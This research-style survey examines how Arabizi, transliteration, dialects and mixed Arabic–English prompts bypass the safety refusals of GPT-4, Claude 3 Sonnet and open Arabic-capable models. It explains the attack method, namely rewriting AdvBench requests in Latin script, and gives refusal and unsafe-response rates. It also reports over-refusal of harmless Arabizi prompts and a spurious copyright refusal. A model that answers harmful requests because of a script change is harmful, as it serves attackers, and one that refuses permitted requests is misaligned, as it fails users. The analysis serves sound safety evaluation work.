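# Arabizi, Transliteration, Dialect and Mixed Arabic–English Text as Attacks on the Safety Refusals of Language Models

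## The forms of written Arabic and how refusals are measured

Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, and people write it in several forms. Schools teach a formal standard that all these countries share, but each region also has its own dialect, which people speak at home and type to their friends. Many younger speakers type Arabic in Latin letters, scholars use a different Latin spelling, and many people mix English into Arabic sentences. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude accept all these forms. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and where researchers have described the Arabic part of this training, it is mostly in the formal standard. A small group of studies, the earliest from 2024, tests whether a model that refuses a request in standard Arabic also refuses it in the other forms. The results depend partly on the form and partly on what the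 researchers count.

### One sentence in several forms

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the language of newspapers, schoolbooks and official letters, but hardly anyone speaks it at home. *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) describes how people across the Arab world use MSA for formal purposes and dialects for everyday conversation and informal writing. Linguists call this diglossia. The usual dialect groups are Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinians), Gulf, and Maghrebi, which includes Moroccan. They differ from MSA and from one another in common words as well as pronunciation.

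Arabizi is informal Arabic written in Latin letters, with digits for some sounds that English lacks. Its name blends the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English", and it is also called chatspeak or the Arabic chat alphabet. It spread with early mobile phones and chat programs, many of which could not display Arabic script. *Arabizi vs LLMs* (Al Almaoui, Bouillon and Hengchen, 2025) describes it as a way of writing the spoken dialects that is common on social media and has no formal structure. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) adds that its typical users are young native speakers when texting, some because their keyboards make Arabic awkward to type and some because they write Arabic script poorly.

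Transliteration also writes Arabic in Latin letters, but it follows a fixed system with accented characters. Its users are mostly learners, linguists and library cataloguers, along with developers whose software handles Arabic script badly. Few native speakers would write a message in it.

The sentence "How are you this morning?", addressed to a man, comes out like this:

| Form | "How are you this morning?" |
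|---|---|
| MSA | كيف حالك هذا الصباح؟ |
| Egyptian dialect | عامل إيه النهارده الصبح؟ |
| Levantine dialect | كيفك هالصبح؟ |
| Gulf dialect | شلونك هالصباح؟ |
| Moroccan dialect | كي داير هاد الصباح؟ |
| Arabizi (Egyptian) | 3amel eh ennaharda essob7? |
| Arabizi (Gulf) | shlonak hal9aba7? |
| Transliteration (of the MSA) | kayfa ḥāluka hādhā al-ṣabāḥ? |
| Arabic with English | كيفك this morning؟ |

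In the Arabizi lines, the 3 stands for ع, a consonant made deep in the throat, because the digit looks like the letter's mirror image. The 7 stands for ح, a strongly breathed h, and the 9 in the Gulf line stands for ص, a heavy s. An apostrophe often stands for the dot that distinguishes two Arabic letters, so 7' is خ, the "kh" sound. Al Ghanim and colleagues' conversion table lists the word for "morning" as *ṣbāḥ* in transliteration and *9ba7* in Arabizi. Both spellings lack the first short vowel because Arabic script normally leaves it out.

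Arabizi has no official spelling. An Egyptian could just as well type "3amil eih elnaharda el sobh", without the 7. Many people in the Gulf use the digit 9 for a heavy s, and Moroccans use it for q. Moroccans, whose second language is usually French, also tend to write "ch" where Egyptians write "sh". Hamed and colleagues point out that an Arabizi spelling does not map one-to-one onto an Arabic word, whereas a systematic transliteration does, so a program that converts Arabizi back into Arabic script has to guess the word.

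Code-switching is the mixing of two languages in one message. A writer may change language between sentences or add only a tag, such as "Okay" at the start of an Arabic sentence. Writers also switch within a sentence ("My project" in Arabic, "is in the field of computer vision" in English) or even within a word, by attaching an Arabic article or verb prefix to an English stem. In their survey, Hamed and colleagues list studies of Arabic mixed with English in Egypt, Jordan, Palestine, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and with both French and English in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon. They suspect that people code-switch less in writing than in speech because they have to change scripts, and that some use Arabizi to avoid this. In "kefak this morning?" both languages are in Latin letters, so the script doesn't show where the Arabic ends. Hamed and colleagues also count switches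 between MSA and a dialect as code-switching, but the safety tests concern Arabic mixed with English.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then train it on example prompts paired with the answers they want, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some of these prompts are harmful requests, paired with refusals.

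Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) describe a small version of the process in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They machine-translated the harmful prompts of BeaverTails, an English collection, into MSA and set a refusal as the right answer to each. They mixed these with ordinary Arabic requests and helpful answers. In a second stage, they used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For 10,000 harmful prompts, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one a harmful completion. Another 10,000 pairs had harmless prompts, and in one variant the refusal was the rejected answer, so that the model also had examples of when refusing is a mistake.

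Developers of Arabic models train them in a similar order. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi et al., 2026) reports that Fanar, a model from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, went through several rounds of SFT and then preference training. The large American developers have relied heavily on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train the model.

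In all of these steps, the model generalises from examples and is not given a list of forbidden topics, so only testing can show whether a habit it learned from MSA examples carries over to Arabizi.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. Many well-known jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-plays or ciphers, take some skill to write. Al Ghanim and colleagues stress that an Arabic speaker who knows the Latin alphabet can write in Arabizi with no extra effort. Arabizi is therefore unusual among attacks, because a person might type a harmful request in it out of habit, without meaning to bypass the model's safeguards, and the effect on the model would be the same.

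### Prompts and judges

Researchers test refusals with harmful prompts, and two prompt sets recur in the Arabic studies. AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023) contains 520 harmful requests in English, so researchers must translate them before testing in Arabic. AraSafe (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) contains about 12,000 prompts that Arabic speakers wrote themselves, most of them harmless.

For AraSafe, 110 participants, 74 of them from Egypt and 23 from Syria, typed questions to chat models over three months. The researchers drew a random tenth of the more than 120,000 prompts, and two annotators sorted each one into a safe class or one of eight kinds of harm. The annotators agreed on whether a prompt was safe or harmful 97% of the time. The final set has 12,141 prompts, 10,883 of them safe.

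AraSafe participants were asked to write in MSA, in their own dialect and, where it suited, in English. Even so, an automatic dialect identifier classed 84% of the prompts as MSA, and a manual check of 500 put the share closer to 90%. Abdelnasser and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to address chat models in dialect because they use it every day. But the AraSafe participants are a weak guide to ordinary users. All of them held a university degree, and they were doing paid work for a study, which probably encouraged formal writing. Neither paper has logs of everyday conversations that could show which form people use more.

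A judge labels each of the model's responses. In the 2024 study, the researchers did this themselves, reading the outputs one by one. More often the judge is a safeguard model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. Companies also use such classifiers as live filters on what users type and what the chat model returns. One of them, Qwen3Guard, gives each response two labels, one for whether the content is safe and one for whether the chat model refused. A study's main number depends on which label the researchers use. Zbib and colleagues used the refusal label. Abdelnasser and colleagues count unsafe responses, and they call the difference in that count between a dialect and MSA the Dialect Shift. All kinds of judges make errors, and they make more on Arabizi than on MSA.

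### Three rates

The studies report some version of these three quantities:

- Unsafe-response rate = harmful answers to harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts. Many papers call it the attack success rate, or ASR.
- H, the harmful-prompt refusal rate = refusals of harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts.
- B, the benign refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts.

Subtracting H from the total can overstate the unsafe-response rate, because models sometimes neither refuse nor comply, especially with text they process poorly. Al Ghanim and colleagues needed five categories to describe the responses they saw. Two were refusals: a flat one, and one that offers advice instead, for example by warning that the act is illegal. The other three were translating the prompt or converting it into Arabic script, misunderstanding it, and giving an unsafe answer. In one misunderstanding,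 the model gave information about an Egyptian desert that shared its name with the object in the request. That response is harmless, but an automatic judge looking for refusals would not count it as one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each receive 100 harmful prompts in Arabizi:

| Response | Model that reads Arabizi badly | Model that reads Arabizi well |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 30 | 30 |
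| Misunderstands | 45 | 4 |
| Only translates the prompt | 13 | 2 |
| Redirects the user to something safe | 6 | 4 |
| Gives a harmful answer | 6 | 60 |
| **H** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Unsafe-response rate** | **6%** | **60%** |

H is the same in both cases, but the rate of harmful answers differs tenfold. An H of 30% shows only that at most 70% of the responses are harmful, assuming no response counts as both a refusal and a harmful answer. Comparing H between written forms can mislead in the same way. If the model that reads Arabizi poorly refused 90 of the same prompts in MSA and answered 8 of them harmfully, switching to Arabizi would lower H by 60 percentage points, yet the unsafe-response rate would also fall, from 8% to 6%. That 6% is weak evidence of safety because it depends on the model's poor reading of Arabizi, and a later version may read it better.

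Real responses show the same mixture. Zbib and colleagues had two annotators audit 300 responses without seeing the automatic labels. Among the responses to harmful prompts, 44 contained no effective refusal. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user to something safe. A little over half of the non-refusals were therefore plainly harmful, or about three quarters counting the mixed ones. Only ten of the 44 answered Arabizi prompts, which is too few for a breakdown, though one would expect confused responses to be most common in Arabizi.

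The two papers also define refusal differently. Al Ghanim and colleagues count a response that redirects a harmful request to a safe subject as an "advice" refusal, while Zbib and colleagues count safe redirection as a non-refusal. Their refusal rates would therefore not be directly comparable even with the same models and prompts.

### Why H needs B beside it

A model that refused everything would have a perfect H of 100% and an unsafe-response rate of zero. It would also be useless, and only its B of 100% would reveal this. B matters most for harmless questions that sound dangerous. News, medical, legal and policy questions share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. When Mubarak and colleagues used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to classify prompts, it put a request for synonyms of the word "killer" under violence.

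Training can easily produce blanket refusal by accident. Zbib and colleagues trained five models only on refusals, with no helpful examples. H reached its ceiling within a few training steps, and B passed 80% by the tenth step in three of the models and by the thirtieth in the other two. At 32 examples a step, the first three models needed no more than about 320 examples to start refusing most harmless questions. Judged by H alone, the training would have looked very successful.

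A single accuracy figure can instead hide a failure to refuse harmful prompts. Roughly nine in ten AraSafe prompts are harmless, so a model that never refused would still score about 90%.

Zbib and colleagues address this by reporting B and H as a pair, which they call the model's operating point. One point dominates another when its B is no higher and its H no lower, and at least one of the two is strictly better. On AraSafe, before any extra training, ALLaM, a model from the Saudi data and AI authority, had a B of 19.4% and an H of 86.2%. It dominated Fanar, which had 28.8% and 74.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had 8.3% and 69.9%. It refused fewer harmful requests than ALLaM but also fewer harmless ones, so neither model dominates the other. Which is preferable depends on the use, since a low B matters more for a service that answers medical and legal questions and a high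 H matters more for a moderation tool.

Developers have begun to report both how often models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse safe ones. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, measures refusal with the 1,254 harmful AraSafe prompts and over-refusal with XSTest, a separate benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, while AraSafe's harmless prompts are mostly everyday questions about subjects like grammar, history or sport. A model will probably refuse a larger share of the safe prompts in XSTest, so over-refusal rates from the two sets are not directly comparable.

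## The 2024 test of Arabizi and transliteration on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In November 2024, Al Ghanim and four colleagues at the University of Central Florida presented what appears to be the first test of refusals in Arabizi and transliteration, at the language technology conference EMNLP. Earlier multilingual jailbreak tests had included Arabic, but only in MSA. The team gave harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, first in Arabic script and then in Latin letters. Claude refused less often in Latin letters, and GPT-4 far less often. When the models stopped refusing, they mostly misunderstood the request or just translated it. The rate of unsafe responses rose by one to ten percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the request was in Arabizi or transliteration.

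### How the researchers wrote the prompts

The starting point was the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, translated them into MSA, and the researchers proofread the result. They then replaced each Arabic letter with a Latin one according to a fixed table. This gave three Latin versions of every prompt. Applied to the harmless sentence from the previous section, their rules produce something like this:

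| Version | "How are you this morning?" |
|---|---|
| MSA | كيف حالك هذا الصباح؟ |
| Arabizi with digits | kyf 7alk hadha al9ba7? |
| Arabizi without digits | kyf halk hadha alsbah? |
| Transliteration | kīf ḥālk hāḏā al-ṣbāḥ? |

The researchers added the version without digits because they noticed that both models understood it better. This is a little surprising, since dropping the digits loses information. For example, the heavy and ordinary s both become "s", and two different h sounds both become "h". In the transliteration, the researchers avoided the Greek letters that some linguists use, in case these confused the models.

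For comparison, the researchers also tested the original English prompts, a leetspeak version (which swaps some letters for similar-looking digits, so that "gpt" becomes "9p7"), and the MSA text combined with a jailbreak technique already known from English. Seven versions of 520 prompts, sent to two models, come to 7,280 responses. For the main results, the researchers set the models' randomness to zero so that each model would give more or less the same answer every time. They also reran the test at other settings to see how much the rates changed.

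### Five outcomes

The researchers first separated flat refusals from misunderstandings and unsafe answers, then added categories when responses did not fit. Two annotators went through the models' output until they agreed on the five outcomes described in the previous section: direct refusal, advice refusal, translation, misunderstanding and unsafe answer. They added advice refusal partly because GPT-4 answered a request for a hostile article with an article about peace. A translation does no harm, but it shows that the model could read at least some of the request and did not refuse it. Each test prompt was a single message, so the results don't show what the model would have done if the user had asked it to continue.

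The line between a misunderstanding and an unsafe answer is sometimes a matter of opinion. In one example, GPT-4 responded to an Arabizi prompt with a list of broad kinds of mistreatment, then gave advice on preventing and reporting them. Al Ghanim and colleagues print it beside two refusals of the same request in Arabic script, so they presumably counted it as unsafe, but another reader might have called it a misunderstanding. The study also has no category for mixed refusals, which Zbib and colleagues later counted separately.

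### Results

The table shows the percentage of the 520 prompts that led to each outcome. The number in brackets is the count of harmful answers, calculated from the percentage.

| Model and form | Direct refusal | Advice refusal | Translation | Misunderstanding | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | | | | | |
| English | 99.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.38 (2) |
| Leetspeak | 63.27 | 5.19 | 27.12 | 0.96 | 3.46 (18) |
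| MSA | 92.12 | 3.08 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.50 (13) |
| Arabizi with digits | 11.73 | 5.38 | 18.46 | 60.96 | 3.46 (18) |
| Arabizi without digits | 13.08 | 19.23 | 11.15 | 46.35 | 10.19 (53) |
| Transliteration | 13.27 | 22.50 | 23.46 | 28.65 | 12.12 (63) |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | | | | | |
| English | 99.42 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 (0) |
| Leetspeak | 99.42 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 (1) |
| MSA | 98.46 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.19 (1) |
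| Arabizi with digits | 34.81 | 10.00 | 1.35 | 52.12 | 1.92 (10) |
| Arabizi without digits | 45.58 | 15.19 | 1.73 | 32.88 | 4.62 (24) |
| Transliteration | 80.19 | 10.00 | 0 | 7.12 | 2.88 (15) |

Counting both kinds of refusal, GPT-4 refused 95% of the harmful prompts in MSA but only 17% in Arabizi with digits. Its harmful answers rose only from 13 to 18, because it misunderstood 317 of the 520 Arabizi prompts and merely translated or converted another 96.

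Across Arabizi and transliteration, GPT-4 gave more harmful answers when it could read the text better. Misunderstandings fell from 61% in Arabizi with digits to 46% without them and 29% in transliteration, while the unsafe-response rate rose from 3.46% to 10.19% and 12.12%. Among responses that either refused or complied, leaving out misunderstandings and translations, 13 of 508 (under 3%) were harmful in MSA, 18 of 107 (17%) in Arabizi with digits, 53 of 221 (24%) in Arabizi without digits, and 63 of 249 (25%) in transliteration. These shares are rough because the prompts that GPT-4 managed to read may differ from the rest, and a flat refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Still, they suggest that the rate for Arabizi with digits was low more because GPT-4 misread the prompts than because it was cautious.

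Claude 3 Sonnet misunderstood only 7% of the transliterated prompts and refused 90% of them. Its highest unsafe-response rate was 4.62%, in Arabizi without digits. That is 24 times its rate in MSA, but the MSA rate reflects a single harmful answer, so the ratio is unreliable. Among the responses in which Claude either refused or complied, 4% were harmful in Arabizi with digits, 7% in Arabizi without digits and 3% in transliteration. Claude was clearly the safer of the two models on these prompts. The two models were weakest on different forms, so a developer could not have used one model's results to predict which form would be riskiest for the other.

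Some of the differences are too small to mean much. For GPT-4, MSA and Arabizi with digits are five harmful answers apart. Their 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in which prompts are in the set, overlap, running from about 1.5% to 4.2% for MSA and from about 2.2% to 5.4% for Arabizi with digits. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) had already tested the same 520 prompts in MSA on the same version of GPT-4, using Google Translate instead of GPT-3.5 and labelling the responses by hand. It reported unsafe-response rates of 3.65% in MSA and 0.96% in English, against 2.50% and 0.38% in the later study. Its MSA rate is more than a percentage point above the later study's MSA rate, and also higher than the later study's rate for Arabizi with digits. The rises to 10% and 12% are too large to explain in this way.

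The comparison versions help separate the effect of Arabic from that of odd spelling. Leetspeak drew 18 harmful answers from GPT-4, as many as Arabizi with digits. Al Ghanim and colleagues take this as a hint that attacks with unconventional spelling are not specific to Arabic, which fits GPT-4's results but not Claude's. Claude refused over 99% of prompts in both leetspeak and ordinary English, but only 45% of those in Arabizi with digits.

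Adding the known jailbreak technique to the MSA prompts raised GPT-4's harmful answers from 13 to 33 (6.35%) and Claude's from 1 to 3 (0.58%). The researchers describe both models as robust to MSA even with this addition. That is fair for Claude, but GPT-4's rate more than doubled and exceeded its rate for Arabizi with digits, which they treat as a vulnerability.

Three of Claude's rows (leetspeak, Arabizi with digits, and transliteration) also each add up to about 100.2%, which is one response too many out of 520. The first four figures in the leetspeak row are identical to those for English, so someone may have copied them across. An error of one response changes none of the main comparisons, but it makes it unclear whether Claude gave any harmful answers in leetspeak.

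### Google and copyright

Reading the responses by hand showed that GPT-4, which OpenAI built, refused 24 harmful requests by saying it was a Google AI assistant and could not help. An automatic count would have missed this. All 24 prompts were in ordinary MSA, so Latin letters did not cause the confusion. Al Ghanim and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to connect certain Arabic words with a stock reply. The table counts these responses as refusals.

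When a transliterated prompt asked Claude for a piece of writing or a program, it often replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material, although the prompt had not asked it to copy anything. The researchers then tried a harmless request for a blog post that encourages friendship and love. Claude wrote the post when asked in English or in Arabic script, but in transliteration it replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material in full and offered to summarise "the article" instead. The researchers guess that an input filter wrongly flagged the prompts as copyright violations, but they could not inspect Anthropic's system to check.

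Claude cited copyright in its original replies to 60 of the harmful transliterated prompts. In an appendix, the researchers sort these replies into 22 direct refusals, 28 advice refusals, 9 misunderstandings and 1 unsafe answer. Some of the replies also warned about the harmful subject, so Claude had understood the request. In other cases Claude may have refused only because it mistook the request for a copyright problem, and fixing that error might have made it refuse less often. The paper reports that 14% of refusals cite copyright, but the appendix figures give 50 out of 469, or about 11%, counting both direct and advice refusals.

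The blog post example is a wrong refusal of a harmless request, but it is only one case. The study has no figure for B, because AdvBench contains no harmless requests. Claude's 90% refusal rate in transliteration could be because it recognises harm in that form, or because it also refuses much ordinary transliterated text.

The researchers also altered some prompts by hand, and both models then answered requests that they had previously refused.

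### How far the figures reach

The test's main weakness is that its Arabizi keeps the words and grammar of MSA, while people who write Arabizi mostly write in dialect. Someone in the Gulf would be more likely to type "shlonak hal9aba7?" than "kyf 7alk hadha al9ba7?". The conversion rules also drop every short vowel and always spell a given letter the same way.

Real spelling is much less regular. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers and collected Arabizi spellings from speakers of Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic. People may write vowels or leave them out, so "my love" can appear as *7abibi*, *7bibi*, *7abebe* or *7bbi*. The paper cites earlier research that found 69 spellings of the phrase "God willing" in a collection of Algerian comments. The spelling of ق, the deep q, varies by dialect, but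 Al Ghanim and colleagues always write it as 8 in their rules for Arabizi with digits. Their own sample prompts spell the Arabic word for "about" as *hawl* in one and *hwl* in another.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. The rule-made text is easier to read in some respects. Keleg and colleagues point out that *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain" in Arabizi. The rules with digits would spell these *m6ar* and *m6r*. But models have probably seen far more real Arabizi, from social media, than text spelled by this table. If GPT-4 had understood natural Arabizi better, it might have refused more of the prompts, or answered more of them harmfully, or both.

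The researchers proofread the Arabic translations, but they do not report asking native speakers whether the Latin versions looked natural. Zbib and colleagues did so for their own Arabizi prompts in 2026, and their annotators rated 22 of 30 as natural or mostly natural, 6 as understandable but unnatural, and 2 as invalid or changed in meaning. Natural spelling hardly matters to someone trying to get a harmful answer, but it matters a great deal for estimating what happens when people type Arabizi out of habit. The 2024 figures are a weak guide to habitual use, partly because GPT-4's highest rate came in transliteration, a form that these people hardly use.

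Two models are also too few to generalise from with confidence, especially since they behaved so differently. The researchers looked at open models, which anyone can run, but these read Arabic too badly to be useful. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 misunderstood 53% of the prompts in plain MSA, and a small Llama 3.1 model had the same limitation. The evidence for the defence, a set of instructions to convert the text before answering, is narrower still, because the researchers tested it only on GPT-4 and only in transliteration.

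The researchers labeled the responses by hand, which caught misunderstandings such as the one about the desert, but they don't report how often two annotators working separately chose the same category. When Zbib and colleagues had two people judge only whether a response was a refusal, the two agreed 89% of the time, and choosing among five categories is presumably harder. Disagreements could matter here because there were few harmful answers. If a second reader had moved ten of GPT-4's 53 harmful answers in Arabizi without digits to another category, the rate would have dropped from 10.2% to 8.3%. That would still be more than three times the MSA rate, so the finding that GPT-4 did worse in this form would hold, but the labels aren't reliable enough to justify the decimals in the table.

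The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on its own platforms on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page, so researchers can no longer repeat the Claude half of the experiment there. The rates do not show how a current GPT or Claude model handles Arabizi, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a newer model from either company.

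The closest recent evidence is on dialect in Arabic script. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 harmful prompts to seven models, most of them newer than the two in the 2024 test, and found unsafe-response rates between 0.20% and 4.60%. Those rates are probably too low, based on a human check of some of the labels. The results also don't settle whether Arabizi can bypass refusals, because a model that reads Egyptian or Syrian Arabic well in Arabic script may still misread the same words in Latin letters.

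## Arabizi tests on open Arabic-capable models in 2026

The 2024 test used no harmless prompts and so gave no figure for B. In August 2026, Zbib and colleagues at the American University of Beirut published a test with both harmful and harmless prompts. They gave five open models the same requests in five written forms of Arabic. In Arabizi, three models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. The other two refused most of them but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones.

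### Five models and five forms

The set has 730 prompts, of which 210 are harmful, 270 are harmless but sensitive, as questions about medicine, law or the news can be, and 250 are plainly harmless. Each prompt exists in MSA, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and a fifth version called noisy Arabic. Translation models produced the two dialect versions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the Arabizi. The researchers made the noisy version with their own program. The paper does not give the program's rules, but "noisy" usually means text with typing errors and irregular spelling.

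A language model can imitate the looser spelling that people use in Arabizi, which the letter table in the 2024 test could not. However, the paper does not specify whether the Arabizi words are MSA or dialect. If they are dialect, a model that does worse in Arabizi than in MSA may be struggling with the vocabulary as well as the script.

Two of the five models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, are designed mainly for Arabic. The other three are multilingual: Meta's Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that are adjusted in training, and all five are small by current standards. Zbib and colleagues tested the models as released, before any retraining, and used the safeguard model Qwen3Guard to label each response as a refusal or not. Retraining later raised H in Arabizi for all five models, but never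 to 90%.

### Results

Each cell gives B on the 520 harmless prompts, then H on the 210 harmful ones, both as percentages. A good result has a low B and a high H.

| Model | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Noisy Arabic | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 17.1 / 94.8 | 33.8 / 91.9 | 45.0 / 70.0 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 5.2 / 88.1 | 8.7 / 86.2 | 3.3 / 43.8 |
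| Llama-3-8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 22.1 / 88.6 | 30.8 / 89.0 | 49.6 / 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 5.8 / 78.1 | 14.0 / 78.6 | 14.6 / 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 5.6 / 77.1 | 9.8 / 72.9 | 8.3 / 30.0 |

In MSA, the models behaved fairly similarly, all refusing at least 86% of the harmful prompts and at most 16% of the harmless ones. In Arabizi, the two Qwen models and Fanar refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. When the percentages are converted back into counts, Qwen 3B's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 181 of 210 to 48, Qwen 7B's from 186 to 63, and Fanar's from 196 to 92. Their refusals of harmless prompts changed much less, and Fanar's fell slightly.

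ALLaM and Llama had the opposite problem of refusing too many harmless prompts. Llama still refused 84% of the harmful Arabizi prompts, the highest H of the five, but it also refused 258 of the 520 harmless ones. ALLaM's H fell by about 25 percentage points and its B quadrupled. Harmless prompts accounted for 234 of its 381 refusals in Arabizi (61%), compared with 22% in MSA. The share would probably be even higher in everyday use, where far more of the prompts are harmless than in this set.

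These changes are too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were chosen. With 210 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen 7B's H in Arabizi is 24.2% to 36.5%, far below its 88.6% in MSA. Qwen 3B's Arabizi interval, 17.7% to 29.0%, overlaps with Qwen 7B's, so the test does not show that the larger model is better in Arabizi. The intervals do not account for the judge's mistakes, which were more common in Arabizi than in the other forms.

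The researchers describe the dialect effects as milder in general, and the table supports this for H. Neither dialect lowered any model's H by more than 15 points, and noisy Arabic lowered it by at most 16, whereas Arabizi lowered it by at least 49 in three models. Noisy Arabic keeps the Arabic script, so it works as a rough control, and irregular spelling alone did not reduce these models' refusals nearly as much. The paper does not report how much noise the program added, so it is unclear how rough the control is. Llama is an exception, since its H in Arabizi is only three points below its H in Egyptian.

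### Telling harmful from harmless

The two failures have something in common. A model that refused at random, without regard to content, would have the same H and B, so the gap between the two rates is a rough measure of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues use this gap to compare training runs, but it is also informative here:

| Model | H minus B in MSA (points) | H minus B in Arabizi (points) |
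|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 84.0 | 25.0 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 87.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 21.7 |

Each model's gap shrank by more than half. All five seem to have become much worse at recognising harm in Arabizi. The main difference between them seems to be that, when unsure, ALLaM and Llama tend to refuse and the other three tend to answer.

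The other results for ALLaM and Llama fit this reading. B rises in the same order in both models, from MSA to Levantine, Egyptian, noisy Arabic and finally Arabizi, as if they refused more the further a text was from the Arabic they handled best. Some of these refusals may be replies that the model could not understand the message, which a judge could easily count as refusals. The published B also combines the sensitive prompts with the plainly harmless ones, so it is unclear which harmless prompts the models refused. Llama's 258 refusals are fewer than the 270 sensitive prompts, so it may have refused nearly all the sensitive questions and almost none of the everyday ones, or refused both kinds at a similar rate. The second pattern would be a much bigger nuisance for people who type in Arabizi.

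It is hard to predict which way a model will fail on Arabizi. ALLaM and Fanar were both built for Arabic but failed in opposite directions. Results on the much larger AraSafe set, which is mostly MSA, are not a reliable guide either. Of the five models, Fanar refused harmless prompts most often on AraSafe (B = 28.8%) but least often in Arabizi.

Fanar's results also differ widely between the two sets, even in MSA. Its H was 74.7% on AraSafe and 93.3% here, while its B fell from 28.8% to 5.8%. The researchers warn against treating the new figures as repeat measurements of the AraSafe ones, since the prompts are different. Comparing forms within one set is therefore safer than comparing a model's Arabizi result here with its MSA result on AraSafe. The second comparison would put Fanar's loss of H in Arabizi at 31 points, but within this set the loss was almost 50.

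### What the unrefused answers might contain

H does not measure how many answers were harmful. Qwen 3B did not refuse 162 of the 210 harmful Arabizi prompts, so at most 77% of its responses were harmful. The actual share could be far lower, as it was for GPT-4 in the 2024 test, because a 3-billion-parameter model may well misread much of the Arabizi.

Qwen 3B's two refusal rates are weak evidence of this. It refused 23% of the harmful prompts and 15% of the harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. It may often have failed to understand the prompts, in which case many of its answers would be confused or off topic. But a model that understood Arabizi well and had never learned to refuse in it could have the same rates.

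Fanar refused harmful Arabizi prompts 13 times as often as harmless ones, so it must have understood a good part of them. Its other 118 responses to harmful prompts are more likely to be on topic, and some may be usable answers. Fanar could have given a larger number of harmful answers than Qwen 3B even though it refused almost twice as many harmful prompts. Ranking the five models by actual harm would require people to read far more Arabizi responses than the paper's audit covered.

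The paper shows that refusal behaviour learned mostly in MSA changes sharply in Arabizi, and it is the first to measure refusals of harmless Arabizi prompts. It doesn't establish an unsafe-response rate for any of the five models.

### Current frontier models

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and all five models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the results are a poor basis for estimating how those services handle Arabizi. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report pre-release safety tests in the system card or model card they publish with each major model. A search of their 2026 cards found no refusal test in Arabizi. The cards are long (the one for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages), so the search could have missed a test, and the companies may run others that they do not publish.

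Anthropic's testing comes closest. *Section 8*, an independent online summary of the appendix to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic. Results differed minimally between languages, and 97.84% of all responses were harmless. The subject of the request made more difference than the language. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with under 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary does not specify the script or dialect of the Arabic requests, but they were probably in MSA in Arabic script, which translators and translation software normally produce.

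Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists three multilingual benchmarks, GMMLU, MILU and INCLUDE, in its capabilities chapter. These are exam-style knowledge tests, so a high score would show that Claude can answer questions in a language, but not that it refuses harmful requests in it. According to the card's introduction, output quality varies by language. The executive summaries of this card and of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, give no refusal results by language.

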